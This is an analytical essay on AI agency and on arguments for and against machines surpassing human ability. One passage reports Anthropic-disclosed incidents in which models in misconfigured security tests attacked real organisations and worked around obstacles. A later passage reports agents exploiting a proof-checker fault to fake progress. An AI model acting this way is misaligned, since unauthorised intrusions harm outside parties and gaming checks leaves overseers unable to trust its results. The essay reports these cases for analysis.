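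The early stages give some evidence about safety, but little about rare harms. Suppose physicians could spot any mistake and found none. After 100 similar patients, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%, and after 500, below about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. Weekly samples could later reveal that the system was getting worse, but physicians who checked one prescription in ten would miss about nine in ten mistakes.

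This might be acceptable for acne if the system could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Such a system would also need very little agency, even with little supervision, because it would make one choice per patient and would not have to plan over long periods. By contrast, a coding agent whose user approves every command has considerable agency but little autonomy.

### Test agents in real systems

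Anthropic has also disclosed cases in which its models had more freedom than anyone intended. The company described three in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and a fourth in September. In each, a model was taking a security test that required it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and it broke into real organisations' systems. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

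According to Anthropic's September assessment, the models interpreted their situation differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model decided that it was in a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points, it usually carried on with the attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Whenever something blocked it, it looked for another way. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

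On one reading, people caused the incidents by telling the models to attack something, removing the usual safeguards and mistakenly connecting the tests to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one outside company built all four tests. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* draws the same lessons from the first three incidents as from an earlier breach by an OpenAI test agent, which he considered mainly a containment failure. Anthropic agrees that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents.

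In July, Anthropic also thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, an explanation it later withdrew. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged that it might do real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

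The misconfiguration does not explain why some models behaved worse than others. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The misconfiguration also does not explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

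On the other reading, these systems are agents, whatever they are called. They worked for many hours without human help, got round obstacles and chose methods that nobody had suggested. That meets the standard of planning and acting over long periods towards goals, wherever the goals come from. However, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so the incidents are evidence that models can choose dangerous methods but not that they form their own goals.

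The two readings are compatible, because the first is about who was responsible and the second is about what kind of system was involved. For example, an employee who breaks into the wrong building on an employer's instructions is still an agent, even though the employer is at fault.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) offers a third reading of similar cases, including the OpenAI breach. It argues that a truly general intelligence would question its instructions when events showed that they had become absurd, and that a model that presses on has reached the limit of its generality. If this is right, human-level AI would need more agency than present systems have, since it would have to question its own goals. But people also press on recklessly, sometimes for years, without falling below human level, so the incidents show poor judgment but don't necessarily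 show a lack of general intelligence.

### From adoption to necessity

The usage records fit the prediction that people will hand over more of the work, at least in programming. They do not show that the work required an agent, because Claude Code's users were choosing among the products on sale, and nobody sells a finished Scientist AI with the same knowledge.

Developers and employers also influence how much autonomy people give these systems. Developers train their models to use tools and complete long tasks, and they set the defaults for approval. Employers may then expect staff to work at the speed of an agent, even if the staff would rather check each step. Growing use is therefore evidence of both preference and pressure, and the records don't measure how much each contributes. To show that human-level AI must be an agent, someone would have to find work at the level of an ordinary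 adult that people could not do with the best possible AI tool that is not an agent. Company usage statistics don't include that comparison.

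## Arguments that machines cannot surpass humans

Since the 1960s, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that there are things machines could never do as well as people. Some argue that a machine could not match human performance. If they are right, human-level AI would not go on to outperform people at everything. Others argue only that a machine would not understand what it was doing, which would not stop it from doing it better than people.

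### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas published the best-known mathematical argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check every proof. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G. This would contradict G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

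Lucas's argument uses the theorem as follows:

1. Suppose a machine could do all the mathematics that a human mathematician can. A machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove F's Gödel sentence, G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do some mathematics that the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition.
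5. So no machine can do all the mathematics that a human mathematician can.

According to this argument, machines fall short of people in both performance and understanding. If the argument worked, it would refute the claim that machines will outperform people at everything, because one exception is enough, but machines could still be better at everything else. Penrose concluded more broadly that mathematical understanding in general is not computation, and he looked for its source in undiscovered physics in the brain.

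The strongest reply is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. If F contains everything the mathematician can prove, the mathematician cannot prove F's consistency either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument.

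People can feel sure that their reasoning is consistent and still be wrong. Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of a system for arithmetic in 1902 when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and can see that their considered methods are sound. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers replied that any reasoner, human or machine, that is certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction, so the contradiction doesn't reveal a limit specific to machines.

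Gödel himself concluded from his theorems only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. Nobody has ruled out the second possibility.

### Embodied skill and the Chinese room

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the kind of program most AI researchers were then writing would never match human experts. These programs applied explicit rules to lists of facts, and Dreyfus thought that skilled people do not work this way. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor has specified, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car and may be unable to state any rule. He argued that a longer list of rules could not replace this skill, because each rule needs further rules about when to apply it, and that people avoid this regress because they have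 bodies, needs and a lifetime's familiarity with their surroundings.

Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs following explicit rules could not match human skill. This was a good criticism of the programs of the time, but it has much less force against machines that learn. AlphaZero's evaluations of chess positions, learned through practice, are at least as hard to put into words as a grandmaster's. Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escaped this objection, but doubted that a network without a humanlike body and needs would generalise from examples as people do. Chess engines and language models have since achieved a great deal without bodies, and engineers can give a machine a body where a task requires one.

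In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle used the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle matches the shapes of the characters against the rule book and passes out the characters it specifies. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle would not understand Chinese by doing this, and a computer running a program also only rearranges symbols according to rules.

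The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, work outdoors and still not understand a word. Whoever is right, the argument does not limit how well a machine can perform, because it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If the room gave better medical advice than any doctor, it would be superhuman at medicine whether or not it understood the advice.

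### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, deny performance, and they deny it for every kind of computer. Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Smith is a philosopher. Their October 2026 essay defends a book they published in 2022, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which argues that AGI is mathematically impossible. The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the book's argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

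- The human brain is a complex system.
- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
- It is mathematically impossible to predict a complex system in this way.
- So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, let alone a higher one.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. The philosopher Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

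- Their boundaries and their elements change over time.
- Their elements play different roles and interact in different ways.
- All four fundamental forces of physics act in them together.
- They are non-ergodic, so averages over their possible states do not predict the path they take.
- A source of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- Their relationship with their surroundings keeps changing.
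- They are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

The 2026 essay relies mainly on non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The two averages differ in a gamble where each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. On average, the money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much money after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 50 cents left after 100 rounds, but rare, enormous wins raise the expected amount to over $13,000.

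The connection with AI is that developers train a model by reducing its average error on past examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures the error. A low average error on enough examples suggests that the model will do well on new cases, if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that new cases never come from the same distribution, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. If they are right, a model's success on past data doesn't guarantee that it will perform well later.

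However, the lack of a guarantee does not make success impossible. People have no guarantee that their experience will apply to new situations either. The gamble is also non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which is fair, but it shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent a process from being described mathematically.

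### The objections from physics and benchmarks

The essay answers two groups of objections, one of which comes from physics. The brain is a physical system, and in 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If so, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists themselves, reply that Deutsch's principle is only a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the brain's exact starting state, and nobody could measure about 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything that affects them. Even a perfect simulation, they argue, would reproduce only one course of events, not predict an open environment.

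The point about measurement is a strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle. The point about open environments would count against people too, because they cannot predict an open environment either. If a simulation responded to everything as a certain person would, it would be as capable as that person.

Landgrebe and Smith respond similarly to the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. They note that training might never find the right network, and that there may be no fixed function to find. Both points are correct, but they weaken an argument for AGI without showing that AGI is impossible.

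The other objection is that AI systems keep getting higher scores on tests. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the tests are unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs that developers had long used to compare models. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several developers' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a test designed to prevent such memorization, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap exists because the newer tasks are harder.

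Some of the flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions, instead made models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that a faulty test cannot show that an ability is missing, so their case still depends on the theoretical argument.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests because they cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. Six weeks later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). No training data contained that proof. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and is not a complex system, but they would then have to narrow their prediction.

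They also argue that much human skill is unconscious, and that nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it. Dreyfus made a similar argument. But a robot that learns to grip objects by trial and error produces its own data, and nobody has to put the skill into words.

### Must a machine copy the brain?

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a stronger kind of impossibility than they demonstrate. They model their claim on the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case by showing that assuming one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. At most, they show that no *known* kind of mathematics predicts complex systems well enough.

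The book cites the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future kind of mathematics. Rapaport suggests that physicists might have been just as pessimistic about understanding motion before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems that the book cites calls such systems algorithmic, contrary to the book's view.

The premise that a machine must emulate the brain is even more doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes simulation, which produces the same results by any method, from emulation, which also follows the same internal procedure. For example, two programs can alphabetize a list by different methods. To equal human ability, a machine only needs to produce results of the same quality. People's abilities also vary, so there is no single human brain to match, and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

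A machine's predictions also don't have to be perfect. The book requires self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it either. Rapaport thinks the two should be compared by their number of serious accidents. All models leave things out, and people also act on incomplete knowledge, because they couldn't act if they had to attend to everything. He compares the book's argument to claiming that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket could get there.

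Simon makes a similar distinction with hurricanes. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, it may be impossible to copy a particular person perfectly but possible to build a new system with human-level intelligence. That limit would matter to people who hope to upload their minds, but building AGI does not require copying anyone.

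The book also supports its conclusion by arguing that people cope with complex surroundings and that a machine could do so only with an adequate model of them. Simon asks whether people really cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. Computer models are imperfect but arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. If imperfect models are enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they are not, people don't cope either.

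In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But if the brain can do this without an adequate mathematical model of its surroundings, it is not clear why a machine would need one.

Landgrebe and Smith could retreat to the claim that intelligence requires some kind of complex system, though not necessarily a copy of a brain. Simon answers that computers may already run such systems. A neural network's parameters evolve during training, and the network can get stuck in one of many possible solutions, which is non-ergodic behaviour. Complexity alone therefore does not separate brains from computers, though Simon accepts that someone still has to show that a computer can reach human level.

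### Learning to behave like a person

Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can solve the halting problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer an impossibility proof with a more limited conclusion. They grant that human thought may be a form of computation, in which case a computer could think in principle, but claim that nobody could produce such a computer by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

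They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn human behaviour from examples. Each example pairs a situation s, which n bits describe, with something a person might do in it. Conditions are ideal. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of humanlike behaviours in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

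Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be humanlike. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This is a very low standard. For example, if two out of ten behaviours are humanlike, situations take 100 bits to describe (n = 100) and the margin is 1/n², the program has to be humanlike only 20.01% of the time. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

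The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast solution to this problem would also give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Perfect-vs-Chance consists of examples that pair a string of bits x with an answer y, which is 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts y perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to say which.

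Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the examples, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

This procedure would be fast and nearly always correct. Since no such procedure can exist, neither can the learning method.

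"Intractable" means that no method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The claim that a problem is intractable depends on the assumption, which nearly all computer scientists accept, that a large class of problems called NP-hard has no fast solutions. For n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes n² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

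Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems humanlike until someone tests it rigorously. They add that learning each human ability separately would not help. If engineers could quickly learn the parts and combine them, they would have a fast way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

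*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this proof. The procedure gives the learning method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on these artificial examples without contradiction. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of behaviour, but it leaves open whether one can learn the human distribution.

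If the proof applied to human behaviour, it would apply equally to image recognition, because the mathematics would be the same. It would then imply that a network cannot learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, but one did so in 2012. It would even imply that a machine cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Human behaviour is only one of those problems, and it is far from arbitrary. Chess players' moves obey the rules, and most sentences are grammatical. A learning method can take advantage of such structure. Convolutional networks, for example, do well on photographs because they look for the same local patterns all over an image.

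Guerzhoy considers two ways someone might defend the proof. The first is that the theorem covers only distributions that an efficient process can generate, a restriction van Rooij and colleagues treat as significant. But many of those distributions have nothing to do with human behaviour. The second is that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so no machine could learn some parts of human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning could be much easier if the data included their working. Without it, the task may be unnatural, such as predicting a message encrypted with a secret random key, and failing at it would not be evidence about intelligence.

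Repairing the argument would require a mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour and a proof that this behaviour is hard to learn, and neither exists. Guerzhoy does not claim that machine learning can produce AGI.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to how well machines can learn to imitate people, not to how capable they can become. A brilliant chess move would count as an error if no person would play it. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without copying human games, so a limit on learning to behave like people would not prevent machines from outperforming them.

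### How hard it is to find proofs

The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, also argue from complexity theory, but about mathematics. Their premises are that finding proofs is a central aim of mathematics, that complexity theory measures how hard proofs are to find, and that by this measure they are extremely hard to find. They conclude that AI will not make finding proofs much easier.

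For the axioms mathematicians normally use, no algorithm can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. Even where such an algorithm exists, it can be impractical. For example, an algorithm can decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. But in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that for some statements of length n, any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a constant. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could require 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits.

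Dean and Naibo examined three open questions that computers had helped to settle. One was whether it is possible to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. A program showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The resulting proof took up over 200 terabytes. In another case, a system used a language model to write about 2.5 million short programs in search of a large set of points with a certain property. It found a set of 512, when the previous record was 496. All three results, according to Dean and Naibo, came from brute force, which means generating candidates and testing them. Brute force can settle only some kinds of statement directly:

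| Form of the statement | Example | What a search for a suitable number can do |
|---|---|---|
| Some number has the property | There is a number up to which every colouring contains a same-coloured triple | Prove it, by finding the number |
| Every number has the property | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) | Disprove it, by finding an exception |
| For every number, there is another with the property | For every number, there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2 (the twin prime conjecture) | Neither |

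The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about every number, so a search of this kind could disprove it but not prove it. In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no prominent open problem that a computer had solved, and they suspected that the first might be a long way off. The Riemann hypothesis was proved about two years later.

The AI proofs contradict Dean and Naibo's forecast but not the theorems behind it, which concern deciding all statements rather than any particular one. Dean and Naibo had recognised this gap. Special cases of a hard problem can be easy. For example, numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 have an especially quick primality test. The questions mathematicians choose to study could also be easier than the general case, and the AI proofs suggest that many of them are.

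The proof also bears on Penrose's argument, though less directly. Because it is a proof in a formal system, it does not refute the claim that, for any given formal system, people can see truths that the system cannot prove. But Penrose also thought that mathematical understanding in general is beyond computation. If he was right, much of the work on one of the most famous problems in mathematics evidently did not require such understanding, although Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

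### Limits that people share

Dean and Naibo expect proofs to remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. Someone working through Presburger arithmetic with pencil and paper would face the same explosion in the number of steps. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list dozens of results that limit what AI can do. Many of these apply to people too, including Gödel's and Turing's theorems and limits on what anyone can infer from incomplete data.

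An argument that machines cannot surpass people has to identify something that people can do and machines can't. Lucas and Penrose proposed the ability to see that Gödel sentences are true, and Landgrebe and Smith propose the ability to cope with complex systems. The best reply to both is that people do not meet the standard either, because they cannot prove their own consistency or reliably predict a stock market crash.

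A limit that applies to both people and machines does not determine which will do better. For example, neither could play chess perfectly on very large boards, because perfect play is intractable when the board can be any size, but engines beat every human player on the ordinary board.

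## Theories of general ability beyond the human level

A machine that matched people would not necessarily go on to outperform them at everything, even if nothing prevents machines from surpassing people. Whether it did would depend partly on what general ability is. One theory defines it as average performance over all possible tasks. Some critics reply that people have no general ability for machines to match, and that the best systems will always be specialists.

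### An average over all tasks

After comparing psychologists' definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess with a reward for winning. The intelligence of an agent π is

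Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. In an intelligence test, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers and then gives 58.

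An average can hide large differences. Suppose there are only three tasks, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4:

| | Task 1 (weight 1/2) | Task 2 (weight 1/4) | Task 3 (weight 1/4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Machine at first | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Machine after improving at task 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Machine after also improving at task 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

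At first the machine has the same average as the person, although it is much better at one task and much worse at tasks 2 and 3. After it improves at task 2, its average is higher than the person's, but it is still far worse at task 3. Once it matches the person at task 3 as well, its average is well above the person's. A machine that has just caught up with people at every task will therefore already exceed them at the tasks where it was stronger before, provided that it keeps those strengths. But the machine in this example has only matched the person at tasks 2 and 3, and the arithmetic doesn't show that it will improve further.

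Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the measure to describe the scale from AGI to superintelligence. They note that agents with similar scores can have very different capability profiles, or levels of ability on each kind of task.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and by the evidence so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Even AIXI would not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets a note only by saying yes, but the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player who doesn't know this soon learns to say yes every time and is shot, while a player who missed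 the pattern might say no to that note and survive.

Therefore, no machine, however intelligent, could beat every person on every occasion. The claim that machines will outperform people at everything is plausible only if it means they will do better on average at each kind of task.

### What the measure assumes

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a property of agents. They accept that something could be intelligent without having a goal, but they exclude this case because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. Since they exclude it by definition, their measure is not evidence that human-level AI must be an agent.

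Their definition of an agent is also very broad, covering any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far, so it includes an oracle, whose actions are its answers. High scores, however, require planning. In one of their environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or spend a turn climbing for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting. A system that considers only the next reward will never choose to climb, even if it could explain how the slide works.

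Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only "asymptotically computable", so a calculation can approach the true value, but we can never be certain the result is right. Nobody knows how well people would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

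The ranking also depends on the weights. If task 3 in the example had a weight of 1/2 and task 1 a weight of 1/4, the machine's original average would be 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the person's would stay the same. In the full measure, the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language changes each description's length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

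The measure is therefore of little use for comparing a particular machine with a person, but it shows that general ability can be represented on a continuous scale, on which the human level is a point like any other.

### Why progress might continue past the human level

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems as well as single ones. Their main reason is that digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power:

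- They can take in several books in seconds, and faster hardware can speed up their reasoning or let them pursue many lines of reasoning at once.
- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models already memorise large parts of the internet.
- Engineers can copy a system together with everything it has learned, run as many copies as they need, and pause or restore them later.
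- Engineers can move a system to better hardware.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, for example by averaging the changes that experience makes to their networks.

People also benefit from faster computers, but they cannot copy an experienced surgeon or double the speed of a brain.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11 times a year, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would mean a ten-billionfold increase. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a given system to fall at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

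Genewein and colleagues' argument about groups doesn't require any single system to become more intelligent. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training more researchers takes years. If a machine could do a researcher's work and computing power grew tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of fast human-level systems would together amount to a superintelligence.

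This argument is good for tasks that a group can divide, such as searching for faults in a large program, but weaker for problems that need a new idea. Human groups gain from members who know different things and think differently, whereas a thousand copies of one system may all fail for the same reason. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical systems can gain from working together.

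Some of the advantages could also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep models of the world partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may have less need to find the simple idea behind them.

### What might slow it down

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any superintelligence, as they do to people. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, measurements are imprecise, and some problems have no practical algorithm. Other obstacles could slow progress, including the cost of chips and energy, a shortage of new text to train on, and deliberate restrictions.

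Physical experiments limit the value of thinking quickly, just as waiting for human approval does. If a year-long biology project includes nine months of waiting for cells to grow, a machine that did everything else 100 times faster would still need just over nine months. It could run many experiments in parallel or choose better ones, but it could not make the cells grow faster. In such fields, machines might do all the intellectual work better than people and still make discoveries only slightly faster.

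Learning from human data may be a more basic obstacle. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes an "abstraction barrier" in which systems that learn mainly from human writing may be able to combine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. The report includes a thought experiment in which a current model is trained on the same amount of text, but only on science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concepts of gravitation and electromagnetism.

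However, no person in 1650 could have arrived at general relativity either. The theory took many people more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics, so the comparison is between one model and a whole scientific tradition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the fairer test of whether an AI with the information Einstein had could discover general relativity. In 2025, he thought the answer was clearly no.

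AI has since proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, one of the recent results listed by Genewein and colleagues. Learning from human data therefore does not confine a system to results that people already have. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless class proofs of new theorems mostly as "exploratory" creativity, which finds new things inside an existing framework, rather than "transformative" creativity, which produces a new framework, as quantum theory did. If there is a real barrier to machines forming new concepts, they could still exceed people at most existing work through speed and memory, but they would not outperform people at everything, since some people do form new concepts. Systems that learn from experiments as well as text might overcome the barrier, though the experiments would take time.

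Developers also need a way to tell whether a superhuman system is improving. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott. Training that relied on such a checker would reward the trick instead of better mathematics.

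### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He also co-wrote the fullest statement of this view, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. In it, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people seem general only because they judge generality by the tasks that people can do. Evolution made people good at walking, seeing and handling objects, which are hard for computers, but even the best chess player in history is poor at chess compared with a program that is not especially hard to write.

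They also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. A system has limited computing power and memory, so whatever it uses for one task is unavailable for another. Training a network on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but can hurt performance when they compete for the same parts of the network. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be given to separate AIs.

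In December 2025 Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. Hassabis argued that the brain is general, like a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have too little time and memory to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

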